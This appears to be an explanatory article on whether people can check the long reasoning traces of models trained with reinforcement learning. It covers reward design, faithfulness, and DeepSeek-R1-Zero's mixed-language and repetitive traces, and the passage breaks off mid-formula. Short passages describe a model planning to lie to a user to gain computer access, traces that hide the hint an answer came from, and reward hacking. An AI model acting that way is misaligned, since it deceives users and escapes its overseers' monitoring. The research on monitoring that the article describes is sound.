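# Can people check the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning? Readability of long reasoning traces

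## What a reasoning trace is and what checking it step by step requires

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, it can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A reader who doubts an answer could go through the trace and check whether the reasoning holds up, but people disagree about how far this is possible with the traces that reinforcement learning produces.

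The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides step-by-step reasoning into the query, the trace and the answer. Current models usually also write a message to the user after the trace ends. For a mathematics problem, this message often contains a tidy solution as well as the answer. The model writes this solution afresh and can leave out steps as well as false starts.

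Most users of commercial models never see the trace. OpenAI bills for the reasoning tokens of its hosted models but does not return the raw reasoning. Developers get the final message and, on request, a summary of the reasoning, even with GPT-6.2 Astra, the model the guide recommends for most reasoning work. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left three 2025 models, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, out of its comparison because their interfaces supplied only summaries. Full traces are available from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out a convention for passing that model's raw trace on to the user.

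Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace from the "reasoning representation", the form in which a user sees it. Reading a raw trace and reading a tidy solution are different tasks, so a good result in an experiment on one does not carry over to the other.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An *outcome reward* is a training signal that depends on whether the final answer is right, not on how the model reached it. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program extracts the model's answer and compares it with the known one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this method simple but brittle, since a correct answer in an unexpected format can fail the comparison. For that reason, developers often add a reward for correct format. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the best-known case, learned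 from only these two rewards.

Such a reward gives full marks to a trace that reaches the right number by accident, but none to a careful trace if a slip in its last line makes the answer wrong. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that this encourages any intermediate text that helps the model reach correct answers, whether or not it is a sound derivation. The score also doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the trace.

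The alternative, called process supervision, is to reward individual steps. An outcome reward treats all the steps in a response alike, but as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *VeriLogic*, a response can reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning, or a wrong one after several good steps. They turned the steps of logic problems into items that a program can verify, and report that this produced average gains of 6.39% on Qwen3 and 5.00% on Llama-3.1 over strong baselines.

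In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large set of human judgments on whether intermediate steps in mathematical reasoning are correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) still recommends it. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) cites Lightman and colleagues' work as part of the evidence that feedback on steps can make training more stable and improve final performance.

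Step rewards are harder to supply than outcome rewards because something has to read the steps. According to *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), free-form reasoning is hard for a program to parse, and using a language model to judge it is expensive and noisy. The paper's remedy is to teach the model a fixed layout before reinforcement learning begins, so that a program can locate each claim. Puduppully and colleagues note that the published recipes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, another prominent reasoning model, don't use step rewards. If the steps in such a model's trace are checked at all, a reader checks them after training.

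### The operations of a check

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils remain after a school opens 4 boxes of 12 and the teachers hand out 18. It might write: "4 + 12 = 16. Wait, each box holds 12, so it's 4 × 12 = 48. They hand out 18. 48 − 18 = 30." A person checking even this short trace must perform five operations.

1. Split the text into steps. Simple rules cut at sentences or at blank lines, but Lee and Hockenmaier warn that the size of the resulting steps depends on the formatting a model learned in training. An overlong step can hide several inferences. "They hand out 18", on the other hand, infers nothing and only restates the problem.

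2. Identify what each step relies on. Mukherjee and colleagues define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that suffices to verify it. The subtraction above needs the 48 and, from the problem, the 18. It does not need the 16. In a long trace the premises may lie pages back, and nothing in the text need point to them.

3. Test the inference against those premises. If the model had written 4 × 12 = 46 and then 46 − 18 = 28, the subtraction would be flawless and its result wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error, as opposed to the native error in the multiplication. A checker who wants to know where the solution broke has to tell the two apart.

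4. Discard abandoned attempts. The sum 4 + 12 = 16 is correct arithmetic in the service of a wrong approach, and the word "Wait" marks the point where the model drops it. Going back in this way to redo or replace a step is known as backtracking. The checker has to notice it, and then make sure that no later step still uses the 16.

5. Confirm that the surviving steps reach the answer. The chain has to end in the quantity the question asked for, and the number has to match the one in the final message.

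There is some evidence that the second operation matters by itself. When Mukherjee and colleagues had language models check each step against only its premises, instead of everything written before it, accuracy at identifying errors rose by 6 to 16 percentage points. This is at most weak evidence about human readers of long traces, because the checkers were not people and the solutions came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that does not produce the long traces of a reasoning model.

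A program can do much of this checking when each problem comes with a full record of which quantities depend on which. Puduppully and colleagues use iGSM, a collection of synthetic grade-school math problems with such records. Their program checks that every quantity in a trace is defined before it is used, that each definition uses exactly the inputs the problem specifies, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step defines the quantity to be found.

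In one example, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (sections of gut). The number of organs in a manatee is the number of glands plus the number of ilea. A trace that adds the number of *manatees* to the number of ilea gets the same sum, so a reader who only recomputes the arithmetic will accept it. The program rejects it because it compares the quantities used in the step as well as the result. But the program does not check whether a step should add or multiply, so a trace can pass all four checks and still end in a wrong answer. Ordinary traces come with no record of dependencies, so the person checking has to reconstruct it while reading.

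### Readability, coverage, step validity and faithfulness

Four properties of a trace bear on such a check, and people often confuse them.

*Readability*, which many papers call legibility, is how easily a person can follow the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0, for gibberish or text in a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. A confused argument can still score high if a person can follow what it says.

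*Coverage* is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader needs to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues also score it from 0 to 4, independently of readability. A trace in a foreign language can get full marks for coverage if a translation would show every necessary step.

*Step validity* is whether each stated step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. *Faithfulness* is whether the trace reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Nwadike and colleagues separate the two because a model may have relied on reasoning that is wrong. They also propose testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes.

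The pencil problem shows that a trace can lack any one of the four properties and still have the other three. This trace has all four: "4 boxes of 12 hold 4 × 12 = 48 pencils. The teachers hand out 18, and 48 − 18 = 30 remain." Each version below also gives the correct answer, 30, but lacks one property.

| Property that fails | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | "Vier Schachteln zu je zwölf: achtundvierzig Stifte. 发出十八支，还剩三十支。" | Both calculations are there, in German and then in Chinese, but a person who reads only English cannot follow them. |
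| Coverage | "I remember this problem. 30 pencils remain." | The model did recall the answer, and 30 does follow from the problem. The reader has to supply both calculations. |
| Step validity | "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 18 = 30. Check: 48 and 18 are both even, so the difference must end in 0, and it does." | The model did make this check before answering, but the inference is false: 48 − 16 is 32. |
| Faithfulness | "4 boxes of 12 hold 4 × 12 = 48 pencils. The teachers hand out 18, and 48 − 18 = 30 remain." | A note in the prompt gave the answer as 30. The model copied it and would have answered 30 whatever the working. |

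Lee and Hockenmaier treat a step as valid if a reader can eventually deduce it from the query and the earlier steps, even if the text skips the deduction. By this definition, the bare statement in the coverage example that 30 pencils remain is valid. They judge the skipped deduction separately, under coherence, and concede that such judgments are subjective because people disagree about which steps are too trivial to write down. Coverage is also subjective, since how much a trace must spell out depends on who reads it. Emmons and colleagues therefore tie their score to a reader with the expertise of the person who set the task.

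The unfaithful trace is word for word the same as the original, so researchers can't detect it by reading and have to experiment on the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes several such experiments, in which models often took their answer from a hint in the prompt and did not mention the hint in the trace. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues cut a trace short at successive points and measure how much the model's answer shifts. If the answer hardly shifts, the model had in effect settled on it before writing the rest of the trace. They also describe the reverse case, in which the answer depends heavily on a trace that is vague or lacks key steps.

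Faithfulness and readability are separate by definition, but training can change both at once. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised readability scores by an average of 1.5 points, and training for correct answers alone lowered them by 2.1 points. A language model assigned those scores, and the differences are small.

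Papers in this field use the same terms in different senses, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. In Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, the most common meaning of "faithfulness" is logical consistency with the query and the previous steps, which is closer to step validity than to any claim about the model's inner workings. Roytburg and colleagues found that some papers use "legibility" to mean whether a person can follow a trace, while others use it to mean how well a weaker model can reject bad solutions.

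### Verifying an answer and detecting bad intent

Much of the interest in reasoning traces comes from safety research, where the aim is to catch a model doing something dangerous. Emmons and colleagues designed their scores for this purpose. In their example, a monitor should flag a trace in which the model plans to lie to a user to gain full access to the user's computer. A monitor who finds the sentence stating that plan has succeeded, even if the rest of the trace is muddled.

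Checking a trace step by step is meant to answer a different question, which is whether a person can verify that a solution is *correct*. This is more demanding in one respect, because the reader has to go through every step that leads to the answer, since a single bad one can invalidate the solution.

Checking correctness requires less than monitoring in another respect, because the trace doesn't have to be faithful. A complete and valid derivation proves its conclusion whatever went on inside the model, so the unfaithful pencil trace still proves that 30 pencils remain, although a monitor looking for copied answers would learn nothing from it. For the same reason, a complete written-up solution is often enough for a person checking correctness, while a monitor who sees only the write-up may miss the passage that matters.

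The two purposes also require different samples of traces. Emmons and colleagues score only traces that led to a correct answer, because including failed attempts would mix the model's lack of ability into a measure of its openness. That is reasonable for their aim, but a person checking a solution does not know in advance whether the answer is right, and most needs a readable and complete trace when it is wrong.

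## How DeepSeek-R1-Zero came to write long, mixed-language traces

The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1-Zero to find out whether a language model could learn to reason from rewards alone. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually give a model supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate responses that people have written or approved. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1* that they skipped this stage because they suspected human solutions would limit the model. People writing up a solution often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to it, so a model that imitates them may not learn to check its own work. Without this stage, R1-Zero also got no practice in writing for a reader.

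### The base model, the prompt and the questions

R1-Zero's training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict text by training on 14.8 trillion tokens, most of them Chinese or English. The text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some of its web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues infer that the base model had already seen many examples of step-by-step reasoning. In their account, it could already produce plausible attempts at a solution, and reinforcement learning then found and strengthened the good ones. Some of R1-Zero's habits may therefore have begun before reinforcement learning.

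DeepSeek put each question into a short template written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the template, the assistant first reasons and then answers, with separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek deliberately added nothing else, so the prompt specified no language, length or style.

The questions, all in Chinese or English, covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check each answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. In a proof the argument is the answer, so without proofs R1-Zero could not earn a reward for sound reasoning itself on any mathematics problem.

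### Two rewards and a group of 16

R1-Zero wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program scored each response for accuracy and format. For mathematics problems, the accuracy reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For programming problems, the scoring program ran the model's code against test cases. Responses earned the format reward by putting the reasoning between the right tags. The two rewards had equal weight.

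DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge either the answers or the steps. Over a long training run, a model tends to learn how to earn high scores from such a judge without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking. This choice made the accuracy score hard to cheat, but it left the reasoning between the tags unscored.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the responses to one question with each other. It gives each response an *advantage*:

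Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Here rᵢ is the total reward of response i, and std is the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change, although GRPO limits how much can change in a single update.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and that all 16 use the tags properly. The format reward is then the same for everyone and cancels out, which leaves four rewards of 1 and twelve of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about 1.73. Each wrong response gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. (Some software divides by 15 instead of 16 when it computes a standard deviation, which would make the numbers 1.68 and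 −0.56.)

One of the four correct responses might be a tidy derivation in English. Another might try three approaches, switch to Chinese halfway and repeat itself before reaching the same number. Both get an advantage of 1.73, and all twelve wrong responses get −0.58, however careful their reasoning. GRPO applies the advantage to the whole response, so training reinforces the second response's dead ends along with the steps that led to its answer.

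GRPO consistently favors a way of writing only if it goes together with correct answers, and this applies to chaotic traces too. Suppose 8 of the 16 responses mix languages. If 2 of the 4 correct responses are among them, the advantages of the eight mixed responses add up to zero (two at 1.73 and six at −0.58), and training neither encourages nor discourages mixing. If 3 of the 4 are among them, the total is about 2.3, and mixing becomes more common. A way of writing that is unrelated to correctness can spread or fade by chance, and the reward does not correct this.

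### A weak tie to ordinary language

GRPO's training objective subtracts a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. If the reference is the model from before reinforcement learning, the penalty can keep the trained model's writing close to the original model's.

This tie was weak in R1-Zero's training. DeepSeek multiplied the divergence by only 0.001, and every 400 training steps (a training step is one update of the model) it replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, or about 25 times over the 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore applied only to how far the model had changed since the last replacement, and its divergence from the original base model could grow without being penalized directly.

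Guo and colleagues made these choices to improve accuracy. A model trained for thousands of steps may have to move far from its starting point, and they wanted to leave it room to explore. They also note that PPO, an older algorithm, applies its divergence penalty at every token, which may discourage long responses. GRPO avoids this by applying the penalty elsewhere in the calculation.

One can reasonably infer that the weak tie caused the poor readability. Testing this inference would require a second R1-Zero, trained the same way except with a heavier penalty or a fixed reference model.

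Theory supports the more modest claim that training on outcome rewards alone places no upper limit on language drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, where they define drift as the KL divergence between human language and the text a model produces, averaged over prompts. They also prove that supervised fine-tuning on a fixed body of examples does limit drift. With outcome rewards alone, the expected reward depends only on the total probability of the right answer, summed over every trace that could precede it. Probability can therefore move from readable traces to unreadable ones without changing the reward, as long as they lead to the same answer.

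The proof shows what training permits, which may be much more than it normally produces. It also leaves out any KL penalty, so it fits R1-Zero only approximately. Sullivan and Koller also found drift in experiments. On tasks the base model could not already do, reinforcement learning changed the language more than supervised fine-tuning did. In one of their examples, a small Llama model trained on grade-school math wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem was about the cost of grooming it. A reader would understand each word and still be misled. However, they doubt that switching between languages counts as drift in their sense, because bilingual people do it too.

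### What changed over 10,400 training steps

R1-Zero became much better at mathematics. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for high-school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When Guo and colleagues took the most common answer from several attempts, accuracy reached 86.7%. Most of the progress was on difficult problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, accuracy at the easier levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy at level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%.

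The responses grew longer at the same time, although neither reward depended on length. Until step 8,200, DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens. It then raised the limit to 65,536, and both accuracy and average length jumped. Guo and colleagues attribute the jump to the new limit. This is plausible because a response that is cut off before it states an answer cannot receive the accuracy reward, so the old limit would have penalized the longest traces regardless of how good their reasoning was.

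By the end of training, R1-Zero also used words that suggest reflection 5 to 7 times as often as at the start. Three experts chose the words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Part of the rise could reflect longer responses, if the words were counted per response rather than per thousand tokens. "But" and "however" also have many uses besides reflection.

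The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model picks up different forms of reflection at different stages. But the spikes began around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, and with a single training run it is hard to tell whether they came from the stage of training or the new limit.

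The paper includes an example from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, in which the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and squares both sides again. Someone checking the solution would have to work out whether the second attempt replaces the first or only repeats it.

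After the trace, R1-Zero gave only the answer, without a clean write-up of the solution, so anyone who wanted to check its working had to read the trace.

### What DeepSeek reported about readability

Guo and colleagues state that R1-Zero had poor readability and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one trace. They do not define poor readability, and they published no measurement of it for R1-Zero and no study in which people tried to read its traces. The claim that started much of the discussion about unreadable traces is therefore the developers' own impression. It deserves some weight, because they had seen far more of these traces than anyone else and had no obvious reason to criticize their own model.

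The way DeepSeek's researchers prepared training data for R1, R1-Zero's successor, suggests what bothered them about the traces. For the first training examples, they collected R1-Zero's correct responses and filtered out those with repetition or mixed languages. People and another model then rewrote the rest in a more natural style. Later, the researchers described the output of a partly trained R1 as sometimes chaotic, and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They do not report what share of the traces they discarded. The "aha" excerpt, however, is in clear English.

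Of the defects on this list, language mixing is the easiest to measure, and it is the one that other researchers have studied most.

### Why the traces mixed English and Chinese

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that the base model's mostly Chinese and English training text "might be the cause" of the language mixing. While training R1, they also observed that mixing was especially common when the questions came in several languages. This explains which languages appear in the traces, but not why the model switches between them partway through. A model that knows two languages could stay in the one the user chose, as DeepSeek-V3, the chat model DeepSeek made from the same base, mostly does.

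In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage of training at which language switching begins. They gave models from two families the 500 problems of MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, in both English and Chinese. A program then counted the language switches in the output, ignoring formulas. English prompts produced almost no switches. The results for the Chinese prompts were as follows.

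| Model | Main training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Average switches per problem | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning, human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
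| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome rewards, after fine-tuning | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

In both families, the models trained with fine-tuning and human feedback switched languages on the fewest problems, as one would expect if people write and prefer responses in a single language. Models trained with outcome rewards switched more, QwQ-32B-Preview most of all. Li and colleagues claim that outcome rewards promote language mixing, but they call this claim preliminary because the models also differ in other parts of their training.

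The row for R1-Zero contradicts DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, although DeepSeek had trained R1 partly to stop the mixing, with an added reward for keeping to one language. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. If a change to Chinese has a 5% chance at some point in the trace, it will show up in about one of 20 randomly sampled traces but never in a greedy one. DeepSeek sampled at random in training and in its own tests. Guo and colleagues warn that greedy decoding makes long traces more repetitive and the results less stable.

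The last column also complicates the comparison. R1-Zero rarely switched languages, but the other language made up a larger share of its text than of R1's, so its few switches must have led to longer passages. A person who reads only Chinese may well find one long English passage worse than several stray English words.

More direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who examined successive versions of a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, during GRPO training. The share of its responses to English problems that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 73% by step 800 and 100% by step 1,800. Early in training, the mixed responses were also more often correct. At step 400 they scored 0.524 on average, against 0.386 for responses in one language. When mixed responses score higher, as they did here, GRPO makes mixing more common.

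Still, the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues describe the advantage of mixed responses as consistent, but in their own figures the single-language responses are ahead at step 1,200, by 0.611 to 0.555. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests few responses per version. It is also odd that this model mixed languages so often on English problems when the larger models in the table hardly ever did.

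DeepSeek saw a similar trend in a 7-billion-parameter model, which mixed languages more as reinforcement learning went on, unless training included the reward for language consistency. Other developers have also tried to prevent language mixing. In the training that *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes, a response to a programming problem got no reward if its trace contained words from a language other than the prompt's.

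But GRPO with outcome rewards can also push a model toward a single language. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports on GRPO training that began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned. Some of the model's early responses were in Chinese or Swahili, but it soon reasoned only in English. Training probably strengthens whatever language habits go with correct answers in a given model, and R1-Zero's base model was probably more prone to mixing than most because it had two strong languages and no fine-tuning.

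### When models switch

Most users of reasoning models work in languages or on subjects that Li and colleagues did not test. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested 15 languages and 18 school and university subjects, although they did not test R1-Zero. They identified the language of each line in a trace and computed the entropy, which is zero when every line is in the same language and rises as the lines are split more evenly among languages.

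Mixing was most common when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output wrote traces in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese when given logic puzzles in Arabic. The final answers were mostly in the language of the prompt, so a user could get an answer in Arabic but be unable to read most of the reasoning behind it.

Harder problems led to more language mixing. For the same model, the entropy was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. It was also higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities, even though accuracy on those subjects was similar. This is unfortunate for anyone who wants to check answers, because readers are most likely to need the trace on hard technical problems. The figures probably understate the mixing, because the software usually could not classify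 a line that itself mixed languages and labeled it "unknown".

A model can also learn to mix languages by imitation. Wang and colleagues compared three models trained on R1's output with the original models. On average, all three mixed languages more than the originals, and in the 70-billion-parameter model the entropy on logic puzzles rose from 0.07 to 0.23.

Wang and colleagues looked at which token each intermediate layer would favor if it had to produce the output. With Hindi prompts, these layers mostly favored tokens in the Latin alphabet, and Hindi script appeared only in the last layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both in the layers and in the written trace. Switching to English may therefore bring the text closer to the form in which the model does most of its processing. That explains the switch from Hindi to English better than it explains how training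 produced the preference, which the researchers did not investigate.

The language switches that Li and colleagues found most often in the traces of QwQ-32B-Preview were single words or short phrases. In one Chinese sentence, the model wrote the English word "undefined", which takes one token, while the Chinese equivalents take two. It also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". A bilingual reader would have little trouble with any of these. Less often, the model changed language entirely when it got stuck, and it often still failed to solve the problem.

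Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages and found that language switches often served to translate part of the question or quote it in the original. For most prompt languages, the models reasoned mainly in English, but for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts they often reasoned mainly in Chinese, which is unrelated to those three languages.

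### Whether switching helps

If switching languages makes models more accurate, restricting them to a readable single-language trace would make them less accurate. Li and colleagues call language mixing a strategic behavior, and they have some evidence that it affects accuracy. Forcing QwQ-32B-Preview to answer Chinese prompts only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points but raised its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

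Their study of individual switches suggests that most make no difference. They generated solutions with and without a switch at a given point and compared the final answers. At 1,699 of the 2,144 points in their test set for MATH500, switching had no effect on whether the answer was right. It helped at 241 points and hurt at 204. The researchers had forced some of these switches on the model. Since switching helped only slightly more often than it hurt, the word "strategic" seems too strong.

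Switching languages at the right moments may still help. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a switch would help, and used it to block or force switches as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and by 2.92 points on the entrance-examination questions. The standard deviations across five random splits of the data were 1.01 and 2.12 points, so the size of the gains is quite uncertain.

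Lin and Jurgens examined which kinds of language switching are associated with correct answers, after controlling for differences between models, languages and questions. In their collection of 7,000 traces, the density of switching (the share of neighboring words that are in different languages) had no significant relationship with accuracy. In a larger set of more than 80,000 traces, which included traces from models they had fine-tuned, dense switching was associated with wrong answers. This association may not be causal, since hard problems could cause both the switching and the errors.

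The quality of the language switches mattered more than their number. Lin and Jurgens had a language model rate how natural each mixed trace sounded and whether its words had the right meaning. Traces whose words had the right meaning were more often correct, but those that sounded natural were more often wrong. Burmese prompts, for example, led to traces that scored high for fluency but used inappropriate words. A bilingual reader therefore has no reason to trust a mixed trace more because it is easy to follow.

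## Length, backtracking and abandoned attempts

A trace written entirely in the reader's language can still be hard to check if it runs to thousands of tokens and keeps returning to work the model has already done. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe this behavior in the most detail in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They warn that R1's way of reasoning may come partly from the many filtered and edited example traces used in its training. Their findings therefore don't isolate the effect of outcome rewards.

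### The usual course of a trace

Marjanović and colleagues read traces by hand to find the parts that recur, then had GPT-4o mark those parts in 400 traces and inspected the results. They used 100 traces from each of four tasks: mathematics problems, questions about a passage that could be false or irrelevant, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. A typical trace has four stages.

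1. *Problem definition.* R1 restates the task, often ending with a sentence such as "I need to find ...".
2. *Bloom.* R1 splits the problem into parts, solves them and reaches a first answer. This is usually the longest single stretch of reasoning.
3. *Reconstruction.* R1 goes back over the first answer. It may question an assumption, recheck a step or try another method, often after a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively". It can do this many times, and each time counts as one cycle.
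4. *Final decision.* R1 writes that it is now confident and gives the answer.

The opening and closing stages each took about the same number of tokens across tasks. Most of the difference in total length came from reconstruction.

In one trace, R1 answers a grade-school question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber. It soon gets the right answer, 3 bolts. The trace then goes back over the meaning of "half that much" three times, reaching 3 each time. A person checking this trace could stop at the first answer without missing anything.

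Harder problems produce less orderly traces. One problem is to count the ways 8 people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. R1 first treats the three friends as a single block and gets 720, which is correct. It then tries fixing Pierre's seat and gets 240, and the trace turns to which number is right. In the 13th cycle, R1 is still working out the 240. In the 18th it starts on a partly recalled formula and drops it, and in the 20th it gets 480. To tell which answer is right, a checker has to notice that 240 counts only the seatings in which Pierre is between the other two.

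Reconstruction cycles tend to get shorter as the trace goes on, but roughly every fifth one is longer. This pattern varied a lot between questions. In the longer cycles, R1 usually takes a new approach and follows it through to an answer. In the shorter ones, it either starts on a new idea and abandons it or returns to one it has already examined. Marjanović and colleagues call the latter *rumination*.

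A checker cannot safely skip the later cycles, because any of them may contain the argument that supports the final answer. R1's remarks do not show where the reasoning is settled, because R1 often re-examines a result after expressing confidence in it.

### How much of a trace is repetition

Marjanović and colleagues measured repetition in two ways. One was the share of five-word sequences in a trace that are repeats. The other was a score for variety of vocabulary:

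H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N

Here N is the number of words in the trace, p(w) is the fraction of those words that are w, and the sum is over all distinct words. The score is 1 if no word occurs twice and falls as words repeat. On harder mathematics problems, R1's traces contained more repeated sequences and a less varied vocabulary. There was also some evidence that more repetitive traces were more often wrong.

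Length may explain part of this trend. A longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase, and dividing by log₂ N does not fully correct the vocabulary score for length, because a trace about one problem uses a limited set of words however long it gets. But length can't explain the whole trend, because the amount of repetition across the four tasks did not simply follow the length of the traces or of their reconstruction stages.

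Marjanović and colleagues compare R1's repeated cycles of rechecking to taking the most common answer from several independent attempts, which makes an answer more trustworthy only if the attempts differ. R1's rechecks often follow the same path as the original, sometimes word for word, so a person reading the fifth confirmation of a result learns little more than from the first. It is also unclear how R1 chooses when its cycles give conflicting answers.

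Not all other models share this habit. In a later comparison, Marjanović and colleagues found that a 2025 version of Qwen3 went through the same stages as R1 and wrote even longer traces. In one example, it added three values of a simple function and got the correct sum, 14/3, then added them again, recomputed each value, and added them a third time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved the same problem in a few lines without going back. However, the text that Marjanović and colleagues print for gpt-oss has typeset equations and a boxed answer, and looks more like a final message than a raw trace, so the comparison may overstate the difference.

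### Overthinking and underthinking

Researchers noticed the excess length before R1 came out. In December 2024, Chen, Xu and colleagues showed in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* that models built in the style of OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, used far more tokens than conventional models to add 2 and 3. They called this *overthinking*. Most early work on overthinking used mathematics and science problems. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) extended the measurements to simple questions in other fields.

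Models can answer many easy questions correctly without a reasoning trace. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) has a set of easy questions, meant to expose overthinking, and a set of hard ones. Without thinking first, a large Qwen3 model got 96.9% of the easy questions right but only 18.9% of the hard ones. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 95.3% and 9.8%.

R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Marjanović and colleagues cut its traces off at various lengths and made it answer immediately. They could remove nearly half the tokens without substantially reducing accuracy, which means that much of the text a checker would have to read contributed little to the answers.

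Asking for a shorter trace has little effect. When Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 problems from the 2024 AIME together with a token budget, it used about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget was. Raising the budget from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens made the traces only about 5% longer. Developers can train a model to write shorter traces, but the model becomes somewhat less accurate.

On hard problems, a model may give up on a good approach too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named this *underthinking* in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They tested R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview and split each response into "thoughts", meaning separate approaches to the problem. On average, wrong responses contained 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach than correct ones. Conventional models showed no significant difference in length between correct and wrong responses.

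In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview had to work with two equations that describe ellipses. Its first thought recognized the ellipses and set the two expressions equal, which could have led to the solution. The model dropped this approach after 411 tokens, went through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess after 7,681 tokens. Wang and colleagues turned such cases into a score, which they average over all N wrong responses:

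ξ = (1/N) Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ / Tᵢ)

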